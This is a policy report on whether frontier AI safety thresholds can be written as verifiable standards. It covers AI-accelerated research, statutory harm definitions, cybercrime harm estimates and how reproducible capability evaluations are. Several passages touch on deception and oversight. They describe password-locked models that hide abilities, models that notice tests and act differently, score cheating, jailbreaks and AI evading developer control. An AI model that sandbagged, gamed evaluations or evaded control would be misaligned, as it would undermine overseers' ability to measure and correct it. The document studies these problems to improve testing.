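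After METR published its assessment in November, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra wrote that on her reading Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, as thezvi also reports. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, agreed that AI was speeding up research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

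Assessors with the same evidence struggled to agree. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

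The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone accounts for a rate of about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly explains much of the increase, so whether it has been met need not depend on the exact share. The common threshold refers to a model "causing" the progress, which is stricter. To check it, Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for a jump in computing power, or for unusually fast gains on tests of AI research. But they also argue that faster progress increases other risks whatever its cause. A committee could therefore leave the cause out, as the draft clause above does. The drawback is that a company that simply bought many more chips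 might need the safeguards too.

Anthropic has used other evidence that would be harder to put in a standard. In informal polls, staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, but its own models make the ratings. A standard could hardly accept these ratings without an independent check on a sample of them.

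### Precursor capabilities

An acceleration can be detected only after it has begun, so a committee might prefer to regulate something earlier. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes replacing today's thresholds with precursory capabilities, which are smaller skills a model must have before it can reach the dangerous one. A standards body such as ISO, IEC or the American NIST would publish a list of these skills, ordered by how close each is to the dangerous capability, and all developers would tie their safeguards to it. Each skill would be narrower than "automated research" and therefore easier to test.

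Some tests that could be used to set such a limit already exist. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before Anthropic released it. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Software can time the training run, so a committee could set a limit on that time. METR had ten business days of access for the tests and did not present its evaluation as a check on any of Anthropic's thresholds.

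Pistillo discusses several objections. Understanding of AI capabilities may be too limited for a reliable list, experts may never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, and standards take years to write. It might also be easier to define "meaningful" assistance properly than to break it into parts. He replies that developers could start by working through the Frontier Model Forum to list the skills they already agree on, then pass the list to ISO and IEC later. He cites SERT, a method for rating the energy efficiency of servers, which began in an industry consortium before ISO and IEC adopted it.

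That reply deals with the delay better than with the disagreement. If a skill really is necessary for automated research, a model's failure on a well-elicited test of that skill is reassuring. But a test cannot establish that the skill is necessary. Someone has to judge that no other route exists, and METR's findings at Anthropic show how that judgement can be wrong. A committee might reasonably have listed the ability to complete a research project alone as a precursor to a large acceleration. Yet Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while its researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, Infobae reports, so a clause based on that precursor could have missed the acceleration. METR's review of the February report had criticised Anthropic for similarly neglecting the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

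Passing a precursor test, however, shows little about whether a model is dangerous. Writing working code is surely necessary for automated AI research, but many harmless models can do it, and a limit based on that skill would require safeguards for nearly all of them. Skills closer to the dangerous capability, such as choosing a promising research direction, would better distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, but software cannot easily score them.

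A committee could allow for this uncertainty by attaching a lighter duty to a precursor than to the threshold itself:

*If the model reduces the training time of reference model R by more than x% in any of n attempts, the developer shall report its scores on index I, including those of unreleased models, to an independent assessor every month.*

A false alarm would then create some paperwork for the developer, and the assessor would no longer have to wait for a release before measuring the rate of progress.

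## Can "serious harm" be part of a verifiable requirement?

The draft clauses so far limit what a model can do or how fast AI improves, because a tester can at least try to measure those things. But legislators want to prevent harm, and two American states have put figures on it that look usable as a limit in a standard. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, both define "catastrophic risk" by a number of people and a sum of money.

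### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model did at least one of the following:

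- gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The bill amending the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, has almost the same wording as California's. The threshold for the number of people harmed was originally higher. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives it as more than 100, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives at least 100 for "critical harm", the term New York used before it adopted California's. The number is a policy choice, and halving it did not change how easy the definition is to check.

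After a disaster, investigators can count the dead and add up the damage. SB 53's wording leaves more room for dispute than its figures, because the law does not define "serious injury", "single incident" or "materially contribute". Suppose a worm built by a model costs 100,000 firms $20,000 each. The damage is $2 billion, and a court might well treat the outbreak as one incident. If criminals instead use the same model for 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the total loss is the same, but no single incident comes near the threshold.

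A committee could settle these points with better definitions. It would still lack a figure for likelihood, since the statutes put a number on how bad the harm is but describe its probability only as "foreseeable and material". A drafter could supply one:

*The chance that the model materially contributes to a catastrophic incident shall be less than p per year.*

This clause could be completely precise, but no tester could determine before a release whether a model meets it. The statutory definition can therefore identify the harm a standard addresses, or the incidents a developer must report, but it does not provide a test for new models.

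One of SB 53's exclusions would be worth copying in a standard. The law disregards risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a competitor's model provides the same information.

### What AI adds to cybercrime

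The expected-harm formula of Anterola and colleagues also gives the harm that AI adds each year. For one type of attack, this is

ΔH = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the average damage per success. The subscript 1 marks the values with AI and 0 those without it. The total is the sum over all types of attack.

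Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take it from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures on security spending. The total includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

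They then divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and assume how many extra attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause. For ransomware against large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, a success rate of 50% and damage of $4 million per success, which makes $100 billion. They assume that AI adds 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

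Over all ten types, a model on open sale adds $67.9 billion a year.

The 60% comes from Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Using it here assumes that real companies are as easy to attack as a simulated network without defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of a complete attack by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, and got 8.4%. They call the sevenfold difference an open question and use the 60%.

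Most of the total does not depend on the range. About 73% comes from phishing, fraud, common malware and ransomware against smaller firms, where the number of extra attempts and their success rates are assumptions. In this calculation, a model that never completes the range still adds $49.9 billion, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completes it in two of ten attempts. If a standard set the limit at $1 billion a year, Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed it about fiftyfold without having completed a single attack, so the estimate would be of little use in deciding which models need stronger safeguards.

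### Which conclusions survive?

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the added harm by an access factor, which is 1 for a model on open sale and 2 for one that anyone can download. For a model that only vetted customers can use, the factor ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Anterola and colleagues describe these factors as their own priors, or unmeasured assumptions. They use $1 billion a year as a reference point.

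The table shows how the results change with the inputs. The first three rows and the $18.3 billion figure are theirs, and the other figures follow from their inputs.

| Inputs | Added harm per year, open sale | Added harm per year, vetted customers |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Cybercrime baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Cybercrime baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $0.63 billion |
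| Better defence cancels all added harm from low-skilled attacks | $18.3 billion | $0.17 billion |
| Existing attackers also succeed more often | $164 billion | $0.82 billion |
| The same, with a baseline of $1 trillion | $329 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion, better defence, and 8.4% success against large companies | $0.55 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The central calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. The formula also covers existing criminals who start to succeed more often, so the fifth row includes them, which more than doubles the total.

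The conclusion that open sale adds more than $1 billion a year is fairly robust. It holds when any one assumption in the table is changed, and it would hold even if total cybercrime damage were only the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI, which gives $2.3 billion. It does not hold in the last row, where three assumptions all favour the developer. It also depends on the assumed number of extra attacks, which would have to be 68 times lower to bring the central figure down to $1 billion.

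The conclusion about vetted customers is fragile. It reverses in the sixth row, even though the access factors stay the same. It also reverses if the true access factors are a little more than three times the values used here. Nobody can rule that out, because those values are not based on measurements.

Another problem with the reference point, which Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is a statutory figure for a single incident, while their estimate is a yearly total. Only two of their ten attack types cause more than $1 billion in damage per successful attack on average, and together these add about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or roughly one every 380 years. The same inputs therefore imply $67.9 billion in added harm a year but very few added catastrophes. Some attacks of the other types would also exceed $1 billion, but the calculation uses averages, so it does not show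 how often.

The calculation is more useful for setting a target for safeguards. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a developer has to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be on open sale. Anterola and colleagues calculate this percentage, the access factor, by multiplying the share of attackers who get in, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection, then adding leakage such as theft of the model. If 5% get in with full ability, work at half speed and escape detection 40% of the time, the product is 1%. Leakage of 0.2% brings the factor to 1.2%, which meets the target, but leakage of 1% would bring it to 2%, which is too high. An assessor could test some of these terms, for example by trying many times to get past an identity check, but could not measure the chance of model theft in the same way.

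### Biology has no attack record

Researchers can at least compare estimates of cybercrime with real events. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) work through an example with ten ransomware groups. Each group makes 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million in damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. To check this estimate, they calculate what the groups would earn. With an average payout of $165,000 per successful attack, each of a group's ten members would make about $210,000 a year before costs. They find this plausible compared with Russian salaries and the known income of a convicted extortionist.

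A similar check raises doubts about the larger calculation. In the example, damage is about five times the ransom. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put ransoms worldwide at $813 million in 2024. At the same ratio, the damage would be about $4 billion. The two ransomware rows in Anterola and colleagues' baseline add up to $155 billion. Some ransoms go untraced, and the $155 billion includes security spending, but an almost fortyfold gap needs explaining. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion and that better data should replace them.

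Nobody can check a biological estimate like this. There have been very few deliberate biological attacks, and they differ widely in who carried them out and how. Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of successful sophisticated attacks at effectively zero. The number of attempts is therefore close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and any casualty figure is hypothetical. An estimate can only consist of experts' beliefs about each stage, and no later data will show whether they were right unless an attack happens.

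The structure of the calculation is also a matter of judgement. One very hard stage keeps the chance of a complete attack low, but an attacker may have several routes through it. If there are three independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 27%

A model that includes only one route would put the chance of success at barely more than a third of its actual value. Anterola and colleagues think that two of the six biological stages have alternative routes, but they don't specify how many there are or whether the routes vary with the attacker's skill.

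They do describe a possible biological threshold. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with ranges, and a computer would combine the estimates. A developer would need stronger safeguards if the 90th percentile of the combined estimate exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as 2, and the uplift was concentrated in the hardest stages. With a ratio of 2, the first condition would be met if the estimate gave at least a one-in-ten chance that the model more than doubles an attacker's success. They call this a target specification because the expert estimates it needs do not exist yet.

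Loss of control over an AI system poses the same difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the risks that lack relevant historical data, and reports that there is little guidance on how to express estimates without using simplified scores that hide their uncertainty.

### Setting a limit with a risk estimate

Even poor risk estimates can be better than none when a committee has to decide where to set a capability threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capability at which an AI model would exceed that level. The company would then rely mainly on this capability threshold in its decisions. The risk threshold should inform where the capability threshold is set, but not determine it.

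With invented figures, suppose society tolerates $1 billion in added damage a year, and a certain type of model would lead to 50,000 extra attacks with damage of $200,000 per success. The highest tolerable success rate is

$1 billion ÷ (50,000 × $200,000) = 10%

The committee would then look for a test score that corresponds to a 10% success rate in real attacks, and put that score in the standard. If there were really 500,000 extra attacks, the rate should have been 1%, so the limit may be badly wrong. An assessor can still verify the score, and clause 5.5 of the ISO/IEC Directives leaves the committee free to use uncertain estimates in choosing it.

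The main benefit of a risk threshold is that the committee has to state its reasons. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds help allocate safety spending consistently and make it harder to decide what is acceptable after seeing the result. A limit based only on capability may be easy to measure but still allow far more risk from biological attacks than from cyber attacks, and without a common scale nobody would notice the difference.

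In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a way to produce such estimates. They divide a risk into scenarios, model each one, and ask experts for three values for every uncertain quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws repeatedly from the resulting ranges to show how widely the result varies. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyber attacks and used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. Anterola and colleagues have since excluded Cybench as an indicator because AI models solve about 93% of it, so an estimate tied to its scores would hardly rise for a more capable model.

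*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) presents simulation as a way to compensate for missing data. Simulation prevents false precision but adds no evidence about the inputs. Suppose the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage could each be three times higher or lower than the central estimate. If the errors are independent, the product can be nearly seven times higher or lower. An estimate of $1 billion would then range from about $150 million to $6.7 billion, and whether the model passed would depend on the decision rule.

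This is a good reason not to make the estimate itself the requirement. Clause 18.5.6 of the Directives calls for a method that determines unambiguously whether the limit is met, and Anterola and colleagues arrived at both 60% and 8.4% for the same quantity in one paper. Two assessors working separately are unlikely to agree more closely. A developer also gains from a low estimate, and can get one by making a series of assumptions that are each defensible.

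Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds are the right tool, so it may have favoured them.

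A standard could still require the developer to publish a risk estimate and list every input with its range and source. An assessor could check that the inputs are listed and repeat the arithmetic, and other researchers could challenge the assumptions. The estimate would be a documented argument, and it should not by itself determine whether the developer needs safeguards.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

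Other industries have numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation guidance that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

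Engineers can work towards such numbers for physical parts because they have records of how often similar parts fail. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and a second pump with the same failure rate can take over, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion. Engineers can calculate this without waiting to observe a double failure. The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently, which is plausible if the main cause is wear.

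Software does not wear out. It fails because of mistakes in its design, and a backup running the same program contains the same mistakes. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why testing cannot fill the gap. If a program fails at a constant rate λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is

e^(−λt)

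To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes t ≈ 3 ÷ λ, or three billion hours (about 340,000 years). A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Nearly the same arithmetic gives the 59 failed attempts that rule out a 5% completion rate on a cyber range, since 3 ÷ 0.05 is 60.

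Littlewood and Strigini also put the result in terms of belief. Someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it about an even chance of running for another t hours. A year of testing without a failure therefore supports a claim about roughly one more year. Anyone who claims a billion hours after that test must have believed nearly as much before it began.

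Confirming that an AI model meets the illustrative limit of one chance in 100,000 per year would take about 300,000 years of use without a catastrophe. A single year without one is compatible with a risk thousands of times above the limit. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but attackers learn, defences change and developers replace models within months.

### Replacing the number with methods

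Standards for safety-critical software deal with this by using the target to decide which duties apply. IEC 61508, which covers functional safety (safety that depends on control equipment working correctly), has four safety integrity levels. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest level allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million, and the highest between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Engineers calculate failure rates for the hardware. For the software, the standard recommends more development and testing techniques as the level rises. Higher levels also require assessors to be more independent of the people who did the work.

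DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, similarly sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 where the effect would be minor. One of the 71 is that tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. An assessor can check this from the test records without anyone having to measure a failure rate of one in a billion.

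These standards rely on engineering judgement, not proof, that the listed methods will achieve the target failure rate. A program can meet all 71 objectives and still contain a fatal mistake. But airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and investigators examine the accidents, so regulators can find out if the methods are inadequate and change them.

A committee could use serious harm in AI in the same way. It would use the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to decide which capabilities belong in the strictest class. The class would determine what the developer has to do, such as how many attempts a cyber test needs, whether an independent laboratory runs it, and which access controls apply. Where no test can rule out a catastrophe before release, it is reasonable to regulate the process, as ISO and IEC allow for pressure vessels. The committee would have less evidence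 than aviation committees do, because AI developers have used their methods for only a few years, and there is no accident record for biological attacks to show which methods work.

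## Would two evaluators reach the same result on the same model?

Most of the draft clauses so far depend on a score, so they only work if a second laboratory would get roughly the same score. Makers of steel and cement have the same problem with their tests, and ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, addresses it. Repeatability is the agreement between results when one laboratory tests identical samples within a short time, using the same method, operator and equipment. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when different laboratories test identical samples using the same method but their own staff and equipment.

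Both have a standard deviation. If s_r is the spread of results within a laboratory and s_L the spread between laboratories, the standard deviation for reproducibility is

s_R = √(s_L² + s_r²)

Two results from different laboratories should differ by less than about 2.8 × s_R in 95% of cases, where s_R combines the variation within laboratories (s_r) and between them (s_L). Suppose, with invented figures, that s_r is 2 percentage points on an AI test and s_L is 10. Two results will usually be within 6 points of each other if they come from the same laboratory, and within 29 if they come from different ones. If the limit is 50% and the first laboratory measures 60%, the second could measure 40% and reach the opposite verdict. More attempts would hardly help, because they reduce only s_r, and the 29-point range would still be 28 if s_r were zero.

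To estimate these spreads, a committee has several laboratories, commonly 8 to 15, test the same material by the same method. Nobody appears to have published such a study for a dangerous capability in an AI model. UK AISI and CAISI both worked on Kimi K3 but published one joint assessment. AISI and Irregular each tested GPT-6 Astra, but on different simulated networks. The best available evidence comes from tests in which one team changed a single setting and measured the effect. The size of that effect indicates how far apart two laboratories' results could be if a standard did not specify the setting.

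### Identical samples

A laboratory that tests a model over the internet cannot inspect what is running on the server. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. For example, one provider may have compressed the model to save memory or shortened the text it can take in. Results can vary even on one server. At a "temperature" of zero, a model should always choose the most likely next word, but its answers still vary, partly because of how the server groups requests.

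The Network advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This helps to catch a faulty server, but if laboratories keep adjusting their setups until they match the developer's figure, their agreement is no longer independent confirmation. A standard could avoid this by requiring the developer to certify which version of the model it supplied. With an open-weight model, laboratories can check that they have identical files.

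### Computing budget

The amount of compute a model can use during a test can change the result a great deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on several sets of tasks with increasing token limits.

| Test | Change in token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | To 10 million or more | About 8% of tasks solved only at these budgets |
| Two sets of software tasks | 1 million to 10 million | Performance about 25% higher |
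| Humanity's Last Exam, academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance about 22% higher |
| The Last Ones, cyber range | To at least 30 million | First completions |
| 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, leading models | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| HealthBench, medical questions | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

If a clause required safeguards for models with a time horizon above eight hours, the leading models would be well below the limit at the smaller token budget and well above it at the larger one. However, the horizon figures are rough. In May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its cyber suite, which take people up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon, unless the two-hour figure describes the general trend and not those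 two models.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A budget large enough for short tasks will cut off the long ones, which matter most for autonomy and for complete attacks.

The token budget also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A doubling time of five months at the smaller budget would be about three months at the larger one. An assessor who compared last year's low-budget scores with this year's high-budget scores would see an acceleration partly caused by the larger budget.

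Two laboratories that use the same total number of tokens can still get different results if they divide them differently between attempts. One could use 100 million tokens on a single attempt at The Last Ones, while the other makes ten attempts of 10 million each. Since no model in AISI's tests completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, all ten short attempts would probably fail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* adds that a score may stop rising because the test has a time or turn limit, not because the model has reached its own limit. A protocol therefore has to specify the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts and any other cut-off.

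### Harness and scoring

The harness can affect the result as much as the budget. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. On 3 September 2026, it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context. If a standard set the limit at 80%, the choice of harness would determine whether the model exceeded it.

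ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between developers, because every model gets the same harness. The higher score is more relevant for a safety threshold, because an attacker would use whichever harness works best. The puzzles require keeping track of a long series of steps, as a cyber attack does, but they do not measure a dangerous ability.

After the test, the evaluator has to turn several attempts at a task into one score. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so its average score is 30%. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and requires only one success, the model will pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the evaluator requires success in a majority of five attempts, the model will pass only 16% of the time. An evaluator interested in everyday reliability might choose the majority rule, but the ten-attempt rule better reflects an attacker who can keep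 trying. Grading can also cause disagreement, because evaluators often use another AI model to mark open-ended answers. The Network recommends checking a sample of the grading model's marks against human ones.

### Safeguards and extra training

A developer's safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. If a model could complete 60% of a set of tasks but refuses half of them at random, it scores 30%. An evaluator needs a version without safeguards to find out what someone could do with a stolen model or a successful jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses the safeguards). Usually only the developer can supply that version, so an independent laboratory with ordinary access may be unable to reproduce the developer's result. The Network asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on and how they tried to bypass them, but acknowledges there is no robust way to avoid unintended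 refusals.

Extra training can bring out abilities that prompting misses. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability fully without the password. A laboratory that only used prompts could therefore have rated these models as weak, while one that trained them further could have found the ability.

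The locks were artificial, so the experiment does not show how much ability is hidden in real models. A standard would still have to specify whether testers should train the model, with what data and for how long. Too much training may teach the model a new ability rather than reveal a hidden one. The new ability may still be relevant for an open-weight model, since an attacker could train it the same way.

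### Faulty and saturated tests

Two laboratories can get the same result and both be wrong. ISO 5725 therefore separates precision (agreement between results) from trueness (closeness to the correct value). A test with wrong answers in its marking scheme can have high precision but poor trueness.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84%. A clause that requires safeguards at a score of 85% might therefore never apply. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. The two errors may not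 cancel out, and they affect models to different degrees.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had similar trouble with its mathematics test, FrontierMath. When it corrected the test in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 42% of the problems needed changes, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. As with Zero Energy, a standard would have to name the version of the test, but it would also need a quick way to correct errors. If removing a faulty problem requires amending the standard, assessors may have to spend months using one they know is wrong.

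The corrected tier was useful for only a few months before it was saturated. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, up from about 5% for the best model when the test appeared in July 2025. Small faults matter more at scores this high, because each of the 43 problems is worth 2.3 points.

AISI found that new models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A short test could therefore rank a stronger model below a weaker one, and two laboratories could rank the same models differently if they picked different tasks.

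### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when a prompt contains clues that it is being tested. Two laboratories rarely phrase their tasks the same way, so one may give more of these clues than the other. The Network recommends reporting any case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Researchers do not yet have an established way to measure whether a model has detected a test, so a clause could require testers to search the records for such remarks but not to certify that the model was unaware. Cheating causes similar difficulties, as the scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed.

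### Can a standard require "full elicitation"?

As with the cyber range, a genuine success proves that a model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers chose a poor prompt or too small a budget. "Full elicitation" would mean that no other prompt, harness, budget or training could produce a better result. Nobody can check every alternative, so a clause that required it would fail clause 5.5. Elicitation to a stated protocol is different:

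- *Vague:* The developer shall fully elicit the model's capabilities.
- *Testable:* The laboratory shall run test T with the safeguards removed, using harness A and the training procedure in Annex B. It shall report the score at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens per attempt.

An assessor can check the second clause against the test records. AISI is trying to go further by defining "minimum informative budgets", which requires checking whether a model's results have stopped improving as the budget rises. A drafter could turn this into a stopping rule:

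*The laboratory shall double the token budget until two doublings in a row each raise the score by less than 2 percentage points.*

The rule is verifiable, but it would fail on The Last Ones if the score were the completion rate. A laboratory that started at 1 million tokens would see no completions at 2 or 4 million and stop, far below the 30 million at which models first succeeded. The average number of completed steps rises more gradually, so it would be a better guide. A minimum budget based on how long the task takes a person would also help. Even then, a small change in the score may be due to chance, and a plateau with one harness doesn't rule out a gain with another.

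Cost is another limit. At AISI's estimate of $85 for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, an attempt with a billion tokens costs about $850, and 59 attempts cost about $50,000. A large developer may be able to afford that, but the Network notes that independent evaluators often have little money. It is still unclear whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, but an assessor would then be relying on a forecast.

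### Attempts at a common method

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues argued that common thresholds need a shared measurement procedure as well as a shared minimum. Governments and standards bodies have begun work on such procedures, but none of the procedures specifies enough settings for a threshold.

The American attempt is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST opened the draft for comment from 30 January to 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The Network still cited the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should document what they want to measure, design the test so that results are comparable, and state the uncertainty. They should also decide carefully whether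 to give models internet access, since a model may look up the answers.

This guidance covers many of the right topics but lets the evaluator choose most of the values. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a report in the French-language press, gives a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a test budget. That figure is about a sixtieth of the minimum on The Last Ones, although weighted tokens are not the same as a simple count. A laboratory could follow good general practice and still choose a budget too small for any model to finish that attack.

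NIST AI 800-3 uses data from 22 AI models on three tests to show that generalised linear mixed models can often estimate uncertainty more precisely. These statistical models can separate differences between test questions from differences between AI models. They help estimate the variation in results within one laboratory, but they cannot estimate how a second laboratory's harness would change the result without data from that laboratory.

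The Network's guide is more specific about elicitation. It says evaluators should use the same scoring for every model, but may adapt prompts and settings to each one when the aim is to find its best performance. They should divide the test into separate parts so that they don't tune prompts on the final questions. A handful of questions is for exploration, roughly 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final result. These percentages are a starting point. The number of questions in each part matters more, so a very large test could use a smaller share for tuning. If an evaluator divided the 43 hardest FrontierMath problems this way, only 9 to 13 would count toward the final result. A single cyber range cannot be split into independent parts, so testers would need a second range for tuning.

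The guide explicitly excludes tests of AI agents, human uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results. Its advice still helps with written questions, but it does not provide a full method for cyber ranges or laboratory trials, which are the best tests available for two of the main thresholds. NIST has started to fill the gap on uplift. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, it opened another draft, SP 2400-801, for comment from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027.

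The Network's members have also tested models together. The first exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. The second, in February 2025, concentrated on languages. Such exercises can reveal unclear instructions, because teams that think they are following the same method notice when their results differ. But neither exercise tested the dangerous capabilities in the thresholds, so they do not provide a value of s_R for those capabilities.

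A formal standard is also being prepared. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal notice from the British standards body BSI, describes a Technical Specification for assessing systems that take text and produce text. The specification covers red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour, and is meant to make assessments consistent and reproducible. However, BSI notes that it will not directly set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. The project began on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the listing from the German standards body DIN. In June 2026, ISO still listed it at an early stage, with a working-group draft.

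| Attempt | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | What evaluators should decide and document | Most values, including the budget |
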